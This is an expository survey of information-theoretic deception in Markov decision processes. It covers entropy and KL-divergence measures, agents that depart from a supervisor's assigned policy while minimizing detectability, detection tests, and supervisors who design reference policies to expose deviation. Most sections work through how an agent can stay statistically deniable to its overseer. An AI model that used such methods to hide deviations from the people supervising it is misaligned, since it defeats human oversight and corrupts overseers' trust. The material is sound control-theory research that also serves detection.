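# Information-theoretic deception and controlled information leakage in Markov decision processes

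## Agents, observers and measures of information

In control theory, information-theoretic deception is the study of how an agent should act when it wants an observer to learn as little as possible or to draw a false conclusion. The agent might be a robot whose route reveals its destination, a hired drone that departs from its client's instructions, or a battery that smooths a household's electricity use so that meter readings reveal less about who is at home. The agent's task leaves traces, but the designer has some freedom in how the agent does it. Researchers measure how much the traces reveal, then search for behavior that keeps this amount low while the agent still completes the task.

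### A three-state example

The usual model of the agent is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a known probability of moving from one state to the next after each action. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) uses one with only three states, q0, q1 and q2. The agent starts in q0, where action a keeps it in place and action b sends it to q1 or q2 with equal probability. Once in q1 or q2, it stays there. A run lasts two steps.

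A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, so in q0 it gives the same probabilities at the first step and the second. A finite-memory policy also depends on a summary of the past, so it can follow a rule such as "wait one step, then go". A path is the sequence of states in a run. Under wait-then-go, the two possible paths are q0 q0 q1 and q0 q0 q2, each with probability 1/2.

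The observer watches the run but in this example cannot see the path itself. It receives readings determined by the observation function, a rule (possibly random) that turns each state into a reading. A red sensor at q1 and a blue one at q2 each work only half the time. An agent in q1 therefore produces the reading R with probability 0.5 and a blank, N, otherwise; an agent in q2 produces B or N in the same way; and q0 always gives N. Under wait-then-go, the observer receives NNN in half of all runs, NNR in a quarter and NNB in a quarter. Suppose the agent wants to hide whether it ended up in q1. The observer can tell from an R that it did and from a B that it did not, but after NNN knows no more about this than at the start.

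### What has to be settled in each problem

Measuring information leakage in the example first required specifying what is secret, what the observer sees and already knows, and what task the agent must still complete. Researchers make these choices differently, and the rest of the analysis depends on them.

For Shi and colleagues, the secret is a fact about the state, such as whether the run ends in a certain set. The agent must collect at least a given total reward. The observer sees noisy readings and no actions, but it is an informed observer because it knows the model and the agent's actual policy. In *Deception in Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021), the secret is the agent's actual policy. A supervisor assigns the agent a reference policy and watches whether the agent follows it, while the agent must reach a target of its own with at least a given probability. The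 supervisor knows the model and the reference policy, and sees every state but not the actions.

*Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (Patil, Karabag and colleagues, 2023) keeps most of that arrangement but lets the supervisor see the actions too. In its example, a client wants a surveillance drone to fly fast, while the operator wants to save battery without losing the contract.

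### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) bits.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. In *Information Theory*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) relate entropy to the game of twenty questions. The smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value of a random variable X is between its entropy, H(X), and H(X) + 1. For example, if X has four possible values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, its entropy is 1.75 bits, and a player who always asks about the most likely remaining value needs 1.75 questions on average.

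Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. It is the average of the entropy of X given each possible value of Y, weighted by how often that value occurs. In the three-state example, the secret is initially as uncertain as a fair coin flip, so its entropy is 1 bit. The entropy is still 1 bit after NNN and zero after any other sequence, so H(secret | observations) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 bit. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing Y, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bit. When the prior uncertainty is fixed, an agent that maximizes the conditional entropy also minimizes the mutual information. When the agent's policy changes the prior probability of the secret, maximizing the conditional entropy may not minimize the mutual information.

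Both are averages, so they can hide differences between runs. In the example, half of the runs reveal the secret completely and the other half reveal nothing, so no single run leaks 0.5 bit. Opacity is an all-or-nothing standard that requires every secret run to look to the observer like some non-secret run. The system fails this standard because an R can come only from q1.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

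When the secret is the policy itself, the natural thing to compare is two distributions of paths: Q, the one the agent's policy produces, and R, the one the observer expects from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/R(x)) nats,

where the sum runs over all paths x. (A nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm, and equals about 1.44 bits.) It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate.

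Karabag and colleagues give an example with a choice only at the starting state. The reference policy always takes an action β, which leads to the agent's private target, s3, with probability 0.1 and to one of two other states with probability 0.9. Another action, γ, always leads to s3. An agent that always takes γ has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 from the reference policy. If the agent only needs to reach s3 with probability 0.2, it can take γ about 11% of the time and β otherwise, which lowers the divergence to 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04. A small divergence can be read as plausible deniability, because the divergence governs how easily an agent following the reference policy could have produced the same record by chance. Over n runs, the probability that such an agent reaches s3 at least a fifth of the time is at most exp(−n × 0.044), so deniability weakens as the runs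 accumulate. The bound is about 64% for ten runs and 1.2% for a hundred.

The divergence KL(Q‖R) is infinite if the agent can do something that has probability zero under the reference policy, since observing it would prove a departure. Patil and colleagues conclude that in systems with deterministic dynamics, the agent can hide a deviation only if the reference policy is random. The divergence is not symmetric. For example, for the agent that always takes γ, KL(Q‖R) is 2.30 while KL(R‖Q) is infinite, because a single run that ends anywhere but s3 proves that the agent does not always take γ.

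Mutual information is also a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of the secret and observations and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

Both quantities obey the data-processing inequality. If T is any way of processing a path, such as blurring it, dropping parts of it or adding noise, then

KL(T(Q)‖T(R)) ≤ KL(Q‖R).

Processing cannot create evidence that was not in the data. For the agent that mixes β and γ, merging the two states other than s3 into one reading costs the supervisor nothing, and the divergence stays at 0.044, because those two states never helped to tell the policies apart. A sensor that confuses s3 with the state that β reaches 80% of the time is another story: the divergence drops to about 0.0007. The inequality also gives agents a safe default. If an agent keeps the divergence between full paths low, it stays low for any observer who sees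 less than the full path, whatever the sensor. (The price is that the agent may be hiding more carefully than it needs to.)

### How often a supervisor can catch the agent

The chance of catching an agent whose divergence is 0.04 depends on the test the supervisor uses. The supervisor watches a run and decides whether it came from R or from Q. It is a false alarm if the supervisor flags an agent who followed the reference policy, and a miss if the supervisor clears an agent who did not. In a likelihood-ratio test, the supervisor computes Q(x)/R(x) for the path x and flags the agent if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

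By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Polyanskiy and Wu prove in full, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate. Flagging path x uses up R(x) of the false-alarm allowance and adds Q(x) to the detection probability. The supervisor should therefore flag paths in descending order of Q(x)/R(x) until the allowance runs out. If the last path would exceed the allowance, the supervisor flags it with just enough probability to use up what remains. Any other selection with the same false-alarm rate replaces some path with one that has a lower ratio. Against the mixed policy above, the ratio is 2 for runs that reach s3 and 0.89 for the rest, so a supervisor who tolerates a 10% false-alarm rate flags every run that reaches s3 and catches the agent 20% of the time.

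The test assumes that the supervisor knows Q, though real supervisors seldom do. Patil and colleagues treat this as the worst case for the agent, which seems right.

The link to KL divergence is that KL(Q‖R) equals the average of ln(Q(x)/R(x)) when the agent follows Q. Karabag and colleagues offer this as one reason to minimize it: the agent lowers the expected value of the very statistic that the supervisor computes. As an argument about detection this is a little loose, since an average does not determine how often the ratio crosses a threshold. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, to which Patil and colleagues appeal, closes the gap. For every test whatsoever,

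false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½ exp(−KL(Q‖R)).

A supervisor who ignores the data and flips a coin has error rates that sum to 1, so 1 is the agent's ideal. The factor ½ means that the bound never gets there, even when the two policies are identical. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, raise the factor to about 0.69. They prove the inequality first for a single yes-or-no outcome and then extend it with the data-processing inequality, since a test is itself a way of processing a path into a verdict. They also quote a version from Bretagnolle and Huber's original work, which puts the sum at no less than 1 − √(1 − exp(−KL)), and note that neither refinement is always the better one. The two policies from the example of Karabag and colleagues show this:

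| Agent's policy | KL (nats) | Bound with ½ | Bound with 0.69 | Square-root bound | Sum for the best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always γ | 2.30 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mostly β, sometimes γ | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

All the bounds are conservative because they understate how safe the agent is. They apply to a single run, but divergence adds up over independent runs, so after n runs the bound is ½ exp(−n·KL). For the mixed policy, it falls below 1% within a hundred runs.

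### How often an observer can guess the secret

Fano's inequality does the same service for conditional entropy. Let the secret X take M possible values, let the observer guess it from the observations Y, and let e be the probability that the guess is wrong. Then

H(X | Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)) is the entropy of a coin with bias e. The right-hand side counts what it would take to correct the observer. Somebody would first have to tell the observer whether the guess was wrong, which is worth at most h(e) bits, and in the fraction e of cases where it was, which of the other M − 1 values is the true one. If the observations leave 2 bits of uncertainty about which of eight rooms a robot is in, the observer must guess wrong at least 37% of the time.

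For a secret with two values, log₂(M − 1) is zero and the inequality shrinks to

h(e) ≥ H(secret | observations).

Shi and colleagues motivate their use of conditional entropy with a looser textbook form, e ≥ (H(X | Y) − 1)/log(M − 1). That form divides by zero when the secret has two values, as it does in their main problem. The two-valued form should be used there instead, and it still supports their use of conditional entropy.

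In the three-state example, h(e) ≥ 0.5 gives e ≥ 0.11. The actual error rate is 0.25, because the observer sees NNN half the time and must then guess blindly, which is wrong half the time. The bound can still be attained. An observer who instead receives a one-bit report of the secret that is wrong in 11% of runs also has 0.5 bit of uncertainty left, and errs in 11% of runs. Observers with equal conditional entropies can therefore have error rates that differ by more than a factor of two. Other measures, such as min-entropy leakage, which is based on the observer's best single guess, do distinguish these two observers.

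### Concealing and misleading

An agent can conceal a secret by leaving the observer uncertain, or mislead the observer into being confident of something false. The agent can only conceal from the informed observer of Shi and colleagues, because that observer has the correct model and updates on it correctly. When it assigns a probability of 70% to the secret, it is right in 70% of those cases. It will be wrong in some runs, but no policy can make it systematically wrong, so the most the agent can do is keep the observer's probabilities near their initial values.

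An agent can mislead an observer only if it behaves differently from what the observer expects. In the same three-state system, suppose the observer believes the agent will stay in q0, but the agent follows wait-then-go. After NNN, the observer is certain that the agent never reached q1, while an observer who knew the actual policy would give this a probability of one half. The deception works in the half of runs that produce NNN. In the other half, an R or a B appears, and the observer immediately learns that its expectation was wrong. Because these observations are impossible under the expected policy, the divergence is infinite.

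This is why Karabag and colleagues base their account of deception on closeness to the reference policy. Their agent tries to look ordinary rather than unpredictable, and a supervisor who concludes that all is well holds a definite but false belief. Karabag and colleagues note that the two aims coincide when the reference policy follows every possible path with equal probability, because staying close to it is then the same as maximizing the entropy of the agent's own path.

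### Where the theory comes from

In his theory of secrecy systems, published in 1949, Claude Shannon measured a cipher by the conditional entropy of the message given what the eavesdropper intercepts, and Shi and colleagues build their measure on that work. In the 1980s, the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded supervisory control theory for discrete-event systems, which are models with states and events but usually no probabilities. In this theory, a supervisor disables certain events so that the system stays within its specification. Computer scientists introduced opacity in the 2000s, at first for security protocols, and control theorists soon applied it to discrete-event systems. From 2006 on, researchers began to compute MDP policies that limit what an adversary can predict, initially by making the agent's actions as random as its task allowed. Karabag and colleagues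 take the term "supervisor" from supervisory control theory, but their supervisor has less power because it only assigns a policy and watches, and cannot forbid anything.

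## An agent that departs from its assigned policy

Karabag and colleagues treat the agent's choice of a deceptive policy as an optimization problem. The agent looks for the policy whose path distribution Q has the smallest KL divergence from the reference distribution R, among all policies that reach its private target with probability at least ν.

### The lowest possible divergence

The four-state example introduced earlier is small enough to solve by hand, because the agent makes only one choice. The reference action β leads to the target s3 with probability 0.1 and to the other two states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, while γ always leads to s3. An agent that takes γ with probability g, and β otherwise, reaches s3 with probability g + 0.1(1 − g). Setting this equal to the required 0.2 gives g = 1/9, or about 0.11. The three outcomes then have probabilities 0.2, 0.711 and 0.089, so

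KL = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.711 ln(0.711/0.8) + 0.089 ln(0.089/0.1) = 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04 nats.

The last two terms can be combined because the agent has lowered both probabilities by the same factor, 8/9. A third action, α, always leads to one of the two states other than s3. Using it would change the ratio between those two states' probabilities and raise the divergence.

To see that no cleverer policy exists, sort all paths into those that reach the target and those that do not. Let p be the probability that the reference policy reaches it. By the data-processing inequality, any agent that reaches the target with probability ν has

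KL(Q‖R) ≥ ν ln(ν/p) + (1 − ν) ln((1 − ν)/(1 − p)).

This floor depends only on the two success rates. The 0.04 nats of the mixed policy (ν = 0.2) and the 2.30 nats of always taking γ (ν = 1) both equal the floor for their success rates, so 2.30 nats is the minimum for certain success in this example. An agent attains the floor when it multiplies the probability of every successful path by ν/p and that of every unsuccessful path by (1 − ν)/(1 − p). The supervisor then learns nothing from the route beyond whether the agent reached the target.

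### Two arguments for KL divergence

Karabag and colleagues justify this measure mainly with Sanov's theorem, a result about rare events. If the reference policy, whose path distribution is R, generates n independent runs, the probability that the observed path frequencies resemble some other distribution Q is roughly exp(−n·KL(Q‖R)). Many distributions would satisfy the agent's requirement, but for large n the one with the smallest divergence from R accounts for nearly all of the probability. So if an honest agent happened to hit the target unusually often, its runs would almost certainly resemble that distribution. A deceptive agent that reproduces it therefore looks like an honest agent that hit the target that often by chance.

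This argument has a gap. Sanov's minimum ranges over every distribution of paths, whereas the agent can produce only the distributions that some policy generates. Karabag and colleagues treat the two minima as equal, which is true only if some policy attains Sanov's minimum. Otherwise, the agent's divergence exceeds Sanov's exponent, and its runs differ from those of a lucky honest agent.

Their other argument comes from the likelihood-ratio test. An agent that minimizes the divergence also minimizes the average of the supervisor's statistic, which is n·KL(Q‖R) after n runs. For an agent at the floor, the likelihood ratio of a single run takes only two values, and the supervisor can do no better than flag the runs that reach the target.

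### Why the problem is tractable

The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so an agent could not minimize a sum over paths directly. Fortunately the sum collapses. Under a Markov policy (Karabag and colleagues call it stationary), the probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio Q(x)/R(x) is therefore a sum with one term for each step. Averaged over runs, each visit to a state s contributes the divergence between the two policies' distributions of the next state. If N(s) is the expected number of visits the agent makes to s, then

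KL(Q‖R) = Σ N(s) · KL(Q(·|s)‖R(·|s)),

where the sum runs over states. A deviation thus costs more in a state the agent visits often. Only the distribution of the next state matters, because the supervisor does not see actions. Two actions with the same effects are interchangeable.

Karabag and colleagues prove that an agent cannot do better by using memory, provided the reference policy is stationary. They first set aside the states where the agent has nothing to decide. After reaching its target, the agent should follow the reference policy, since further deviation adds divergence for no gain. It should do the same in any set of states that does not contain the target and that the reference policy never leaves. Leaving such a set is impossible under the reference policy, so it would make the divergence infinite.

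To keep its divergence finite, the agent can make only a finite expected number of visits to each remaining state. Under the reference policy, the chance of returning to such a state is a fixed number below 1, so large visit counts are exponentially rare. If the agent kept returning, its divergence would grow roughly in proportion to its visits. Because the expected visit counts are finite, any policy with memory can be replaced by a stationary policy that takes each action in each state the same expected number of times and reaches the target with the same probability. The stationary policy's divergence is no higher, because KL divergence is convex, which means the divergence of an averaged next-state distribution is at most the average of the separate divergences. Behaving differently on different visits to the same state therefore cannot reduce the evidence the agent gives the supervisor.

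What remains is to find the best stationary policy. Written in terms of action probabilities, the problem is awkward, because the chance of reaching the target multiplies choices made in successive states. Karabag and colleagues instead work with occupation measures. The occupation measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. In these variables the constraints are linear:

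- For each state, expected departures equal expected arrivals, plus one if the agent starts there.
- Expected arrivals at the target are at least ν. (The agent stays at the target once it arrives, so this is also the probability of reaching it.)

Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. To write the objective, let y(s, q) be the expected number of moves from s to q, which is also linear in x. Then

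KL(Q‖R) = Σ y(s, q) ln( y(s, q) / (N(s) R(q|s)) ).

The function y ln(y/z) is convex in y and z together, so the whole sum is convex. A convex problem has no inferior local minima where a solver could get stuck. A 20×20 grid with four actions per cell has about 1,600 unknowns, which standard software can easily handle.

The method also covers tasks with several stages, such as visiting one place and then another. The designer adds a record of progress to the state, so that finishing the task means reaching one of a certain set of states. The method can also handle supervisors who forbid some actions and are indifferent among the rest. The agent then chooses both its own policy and the permitted policy it will appear to follow. The problem remains convex, although Karabag and colleagues have to cap the number of visits. This kind of supervisor is easier to deceive than one who picks a single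 permitted policy, because the agent can pick the permitted policy that suits it best.

### What the agent does on a grid

Karabag and colleagues tested the method on a 20×20 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and can move up, down, left or right. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. The supervisor wants the agent to reach each green cell with probability at least 0.4. The reference policy gets to a green cell as fast as possible and ends up in the red cell only once in 10,000 runs. The agent's own goal is to reach the red cell with probability 0.3.

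The optimal deceptive policy has a divergence of 2.662 nats. The agent drifts left in its first steps, which the randomness of its movement could explain. It heads for the left border because the reference policy moves down along it, which is also the way to the red cell. Once there, the agent can follow the reference policy without adding to the divergence until it nears the red cell, where it deviates again. If chance has carried it close to a green cell instead, it stops trying to reach the red cell, because turning back would be too conspicuous.

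This reference policy follows almost a single route. With a looser one, which reaches the red cell once in 1,000 runs, the divergence falls to 1.462 nats. Karabag and colleagues attribute the drop to the looser policy being less restrictive, but there are two separate effects. The looser policy also reaches the red cell ten times as often, and this alone lowers the floor from 2.152 to

0.3 ln(0.3/0.001) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.999) = 1.462 nats.

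This equals the divergence they report, so the agent reaches the floor under the looser policy but stays 0.51 nats above it under the restrictive one. Of the total drop of 1.20 nats, 0.69 comes from the lower floor and 0.51 from the agent's greater freedom.

The agent falls short of the floor under the restrictive policy because movement is random. To attain the floor, it would have to shift each transition slightly toward cells from which the reference policy is more likely to reach the red cell. Away from the edges, accidental moves give every direction a probability of at least 0.1, and the agent can produce any distribution that respects this minimum. When the reference policy always picks the same action in a cell, three of the four directions are already at the minimum, so the agent cannot make any of them less likely.

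The Bretagnolle–Huber bound uses these divergences to give a minimum for the sum of a detection test's two error rates. The table also gives the version of the bound with the larger constant, 0.69, and the actual sum for the best test on a single run.

| Reference policy | KL (nats) | Floor (nats) | Bound with ½ | Bound with 0.69 | Sum of errors for the best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 2.662 | 2.152 | 0.03 | 0.05 | At most 0.70 |
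| Looser | 1.462 | 1.462 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

The bounds are far from tight, and they make the agent look easier to catch than it is. The last column follows from a test that flags every run that reaches the red cell. Under the looser policy this is the best possible test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 70%. The missed runs are those in which the agent failed to reach its target, so the test catches the agent every time it succeeds. Even with optimal deception, which hides the route, a supervisor who sees every state can tell when the agent reaches the red cell.

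### Comparison with other measures of closeness

Karabag and colleagues compared KL divergence with two simpler ways of keeping an agent close to the reference policy. Both minimize the difference between the occupation measures of the two policies. One uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences, and the other uses the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

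Karabag and colleagues used two environments. One is a randomly generated MDP with 21 states, where the reference policy reaches the agent's target 30% of the time. The other is a road network in northeast San Francisco, with intersections as states and roads as actions. They fitted its reference policy to Google Maps traffic data to represent an average driver. The agent wants to patrol the intersection with the most crimes, which the average driver passes in 28% of runs. In both environments, the agent had to reach its target in 90% of runs. The researchers simulated 100 batches of 100 runs for each policy.

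The likelihood-ratio test was least likely to flag the KL policy, which had the lowest log-likelihood ratios, even though the L1 and L2 policies produced paths that were more probable under the reference policy. A batch in which 90 of 100 runs reach the target is already unusual, but a supervisor who is willing to attribute that to chance will still expect the usual variety of routes. Karabag and colleagues simulated such batches by sampling from the reference policy while fixing the share of successful runs at about 90%. The KL policy resembled these samples most closely.

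Much of this result was guaranteed in advance. In the random MDP, every action leads to a single known state, so the agent can attain the floor, which is about 0.79 nats per run. A policy at the floor generates exactly the mixture of successful and unsuccessful reference runs used as the standard of comparison. In San Francisco the match may be only approximate, because the agent cannot control the random starting intersection. The low average log-likelihood ratio was also expected, since the KL policy minimizes it. A more informative comparison would fix the false-alarm rate and count how often the supervisor catches each policy. Karabag and colleagues show the distributions of the ratios but do not give those counts.

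### Choosing a reference policy that exposes deviation

A supervisor who expects deception can choose the reference policy to counter it. Karabag and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes the divergence of the best deceptive response while achieving the supervisor's tasks. They assume that the supervisor knows the agent's target and how often the agent needs to reach it, which is a strong assumption when the agent is hiding its intentions.

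The answer is sometimes easy, as in the four-state example. Suppose the supervisor wants the agent to end in one of the two states other than s3 with probability 0.9, and the agent wants to reach s3 with probability 0.1. If the supervisor assigns β, the agent can obey, because β already leads to s3 with probability 0.1. If the supervisor assigns α, which never leads to s3, reaching s3 proves that the agent deviated, and the divergence is infinite.

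In general the problem is much harder than the agent's. Another small example shows why. From a single starting state, the actions lead to three final states with these probabilities:

| Action | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| β | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| γ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

The agent must end in q1 or q2 with certainty, so it always takes γ. The supervisor's only task is to expose it. If the reference policy always takes α, the divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.32) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.08) = 1.30 nats. If it always takes β, the divergence is 1.22. Mixing the two equally gives 1.20, lower than either. A supervisor who started at β and made small improvements would therefore never find α. Since the problem has two separate peaks, no continuous one-to-one change of variables, such as the switch to occupation measures, can make it convex.

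Karabag and colleagues prove that the supervisor's problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. They start from the set partition problem: given a table of zeros and ones, is there a selection of columns that has exactly one 1 in every row? In 1996 the mathematician Tomomi Matsui showed how to restate such problems as minimizing the product of two linear expressions under linear constraints. Karabag and colleagues then build an MDP in which the agent must take an action that leads to either of two states, each with probability ½. If the reference policy reaches these states with probabilities k₁ and k₂, the divergence is

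½ ln(1/(2k₁)) + ½ ln(1/(2k₂)).

Maximizing this is the same as minimizing the product k₁k₂ under linear constraints given by the supervisor's tasks. An algorithm that always found the best reference policy would therefore also solve set partition. Finding a reference policy that achieves the supervisor's tasks, but is not necessarily the best, takes polynomial time.

The result concerns extreme worst cases. For a table with n columns, the transition probabilities are built from n raised to the power n⁴, which already has 437 digits when n = 5. The result does not show how hard the problem is for ordinary road networks and grids.

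The problem is nonconvex even if the supervisor knows exactly which policy the agent will use, as the example with α and β shows. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019) point this out in *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, an earlier version of the work, and offer a procedure that finds a local optimum in this case. The procedure replaces the convex part of the objective with a linear approximation, solves the simpler problem, and repeats from the new solution.

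### Two practical methods for the supervisor

When the agent responds to the supervisor's choice, Karabag and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which breaks a large optimization problem into small pieces. The divergence is a sum over states, so each state could have its own small contest between supervisor and agent, were it not that arrivals and departures tie the states together. ADMM keeps two copies of the occupation measures and repeats three steps:

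1. Solve the contest in each state separately, with a penalty for straying from the second copy.
2. Replace the second copy with the closest values that satisfy all the constraints.
3. Adjust the penalties according to how much the two copies still disagree.

Each small contest involves only the actions available in one state. However, the process is not guaranteed to converge, or to reach the best policy if it does.

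A simpler approach is to minimize the probability that the reference policy reaches the agent's target, which lowers p in the formula for the floor and so raises the floor. This minimization is a linear program, which is easy to solve even for large MDPs. If some reference policy achieves the supervisor's tasks and never reaches the agent's target, solving the linear program finds one, and that policy is optimal because the divergence is infinite.

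In other cases the linear program can choose badly. In the example with three final states, α leads to q1 or q2 with probability 0.40 and β with probability 0.30, so the linear program picks β and gets 1.22 nats instead of 1.30. Its choice depends only on whether the agent reaches its target, not on how. α is better because it rarely leads to q2, where the agent has to end up 60% of the time. The loss is small here but can be arbitrarily large. If α led to q2 with probability 0.01 (and to q3 with probability 0.67), it would give 2.55 nats, and the linear program would still pick β.

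The two methods agree on a 4×4 grid. The supervisor wants the agent to reach a green cell, which happens eventually under any policy, and the agent wants to visit one of several red cells with probability 0.3. After a few tens of iterations, ADMM produces a reference policy that keeps away from the red cells, and the divergence settles near 0.150 nats. The linear program also gives 0.150. Their agreement is some evidence that this is the best the supervisor can do, but neither method proves it.

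If a divergence of 0.150 is close to the best the agent can achieve, the supervisor is in a weak position. At that divergence, the bound with ½ implies that the error rates for a single run sum to at least 0.43, and the square-root version raises this to 0.63. The formula for the floor also implies that this reference policy visits a red cell in at least 10% of runs. In such a small grid, accidental moves presumably carry even a cautious agent into a red cell fairly often, so a deceptive agent can blame its own visits on accidental moves.

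### Continuous states

A real drone moves through a continuum of positions and speeds, so the agent cannot list its states and count visits to them. Patil and colleagues adapt the problem to this setting. Instead of a required probability of success, the agent has a cost C for each path, and it minimizes

E[C] + λ·KL(Q‖R),

where a larger λ means that it cares more about staying close to the reference policy. The supervisor here sees the controls, and both policies face the same dynamics, so the transition probabilities cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The divergence is then a sum over time steps of the divergences between the two distributions of the control.

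The optimal policy reweights the reference policy. In state x, it chooses control u with a probability density proportional to R(u|x) exp(−ρ(x, u)/λ), where ρ is the immediate cost of u plus the lowest expected total, including divergence, for the rest of the run. In principle the agent can compute ρ by working backward from the final step, but it would need a value for every possible state, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An exact solution is easy when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the reference policy is Gaussian.

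If the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can replace this computation with random simulation, a technique called path-integral control. The optimal distribution then gives each path a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(−C/λ). At each time step, the agent therefore simulates many complete runs of the reference policy from its current state, draws one with probability proportional to exp(−C/λ), and applies the first control of that run. It repeats the process from the next state. Patil and colleagues prove that the resulting choices converge to the optimal distribution as the number of simulations grows. The simulations are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel while the agent is moving.

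The restriction to deterministic dynamics and the agent's difficulty on the 20×20 grid have the same cause. Reweighting whole paths would also change the probabilities of random disturbances, which the agent cannot control.

Patil and colleagues test the method on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a disk 45 units away within 50 steps. The supervisor wants it to inspect the area on the way, so the reference policy adds Gaussian noise to the acceleration and turning rate. Some of the area is under fire, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each time step it spends there. Under the reference policy, only 4% of paths avoid the fire. The agent used 100,000 simulated runs for each decision. As λ decreased, it avoided the fire more often and the expected log-likelihood ratio rose.

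The floor on divergence is 0.94 nats for an agent that avoids the fire in half of its runs and ln(1/0.04) = 3.22 nats for one that always avoids it. A supervisor who flagged every run that avoids the fire would always catch the second agent, and would wrongly flag an agent following the assigned policy in only 4% of runs.

The method depends on the reference policy sometimes producing the outcome the agent wants. With 4% of paths safe, 100,000 simulations from the start include about 4,000 safe ones. If the desired outcome were as rare as the red cell under the restrictive grid policy, there would be about ten, and the agent would have very little data to base its choices on. Patil's (2025) dissertation, *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, studies how many simulations are required when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. He reports that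 in certain cases this number grows only logarithmically with the dimension of the control. He also uses KL divergence to measure the stealth of attacks on controlled machines, and designs controllers that limit the damage from them.

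## A robot that makes its route unpredictable

The deceptive agents in the previous section stayed close to the policy their supervisor expected. This does not work against an observer who has watched a robot long enough to know its actual policy. The robot can still choose its moves at random so that such an observer does not know where it will go next.

### Patrols with a minimum reward

*Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) studies drones that watch over a region in a humanitarian crisis. Someone who can predict a drone's route can attack a food convoy while the drone is elsewhere. The operators do not know who the adversary is or what it wants, so they assume the worst case, in which it knows the drone's policy and current state. Such an adversary could predict every action if the policy were deterministic.

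The drone therefore maximizes the entropy of its choices while still collecting a required expected reward for surveying the region. Paruchuri and colleagues calculate this entropy by taking the entropy of the drone's action probabilities in each state, multiplying it by the expected number of visits to that state, and adding up the results.

Paruchuri and colleagues believed that this problem was not convex, so they offered two faster approximations, which both combine the policy that earns the most reward with one that chooses uniformly at random:

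- CRLP averages the occupation measures of the two policies, with weights that give exactly the required reward.
- BRLP requires every action to have at least a fraction β of its probability under the uniform policy, and finds the policy with the highest reward that obeys this rule. It then adjusts β until the reward falls to the required level.

On ten randomly generated MDPs with 28 to 40 states, maximizing the entropy directly gave about 10% more entropy than BRLP, but BRLP was seven times faster. CRLP was four times faster than BRLP but lost another 18% of the entropy. With every method except CRLP, a drone that gave up half of its maximum reward could be as random as the environment allowed.

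Randomizing is harder for a team. In another test, two drones that cannot communicate have to destroy a landmine, which works only if both shoot at the same side of the road. If they shoot at different sides, they damage the road and receive a large penalty. When the team had to keep 90% of its maximum reward over three steps, its entropy was 1.06, compared with 3.62 when it had to keep only half. Reducing the penalty for shooting at different sides also let the drones randomize more.

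To check that entropy protects the drone, Paruchuri and colleagues imagine an observer who asks yes-or-no questions, or probes, about its next action. The observer starts with the most likely action and continues until the answer is certain. They call this the Huffman procedure, but their formula counts only questions about single actions, while a true Huffman procedure also allows questions about groups of actions. For four equally likely actions, asking about one at a time takes 2.25 probes on average, compared with 2 for a true Huffman procedure. In their tests, the number of probes rose with the entropy.

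### The entropy of a whole route

The direct problem turned out to be tractable. In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) proved that it is convex when written in terms of occupation measures, for the same reason that the deception problem is.

Savas and colleagues also replaced the entropy of the robot's actions, which Paruchuri and colleagues had used, with the entropy of the states it passes through. Randomness in the environment then helps the robot too, because a slip on wet ground can make its position harder to predict, just as a randomly chosen turn can.

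Let L(s) be the local entropy of state s, meaning the entropy of the next state when the robot is in s, and let N(s) again be the expected number of visits to s. The entropy of the whole process is

H = Σ N(s) · L(s),

where the sum runs over states. As with the KL divergence between two Markov policies, the total builds up step by step, and each visit to s adds L(s). If the total is finite, it equals the entropy of the robot's path.

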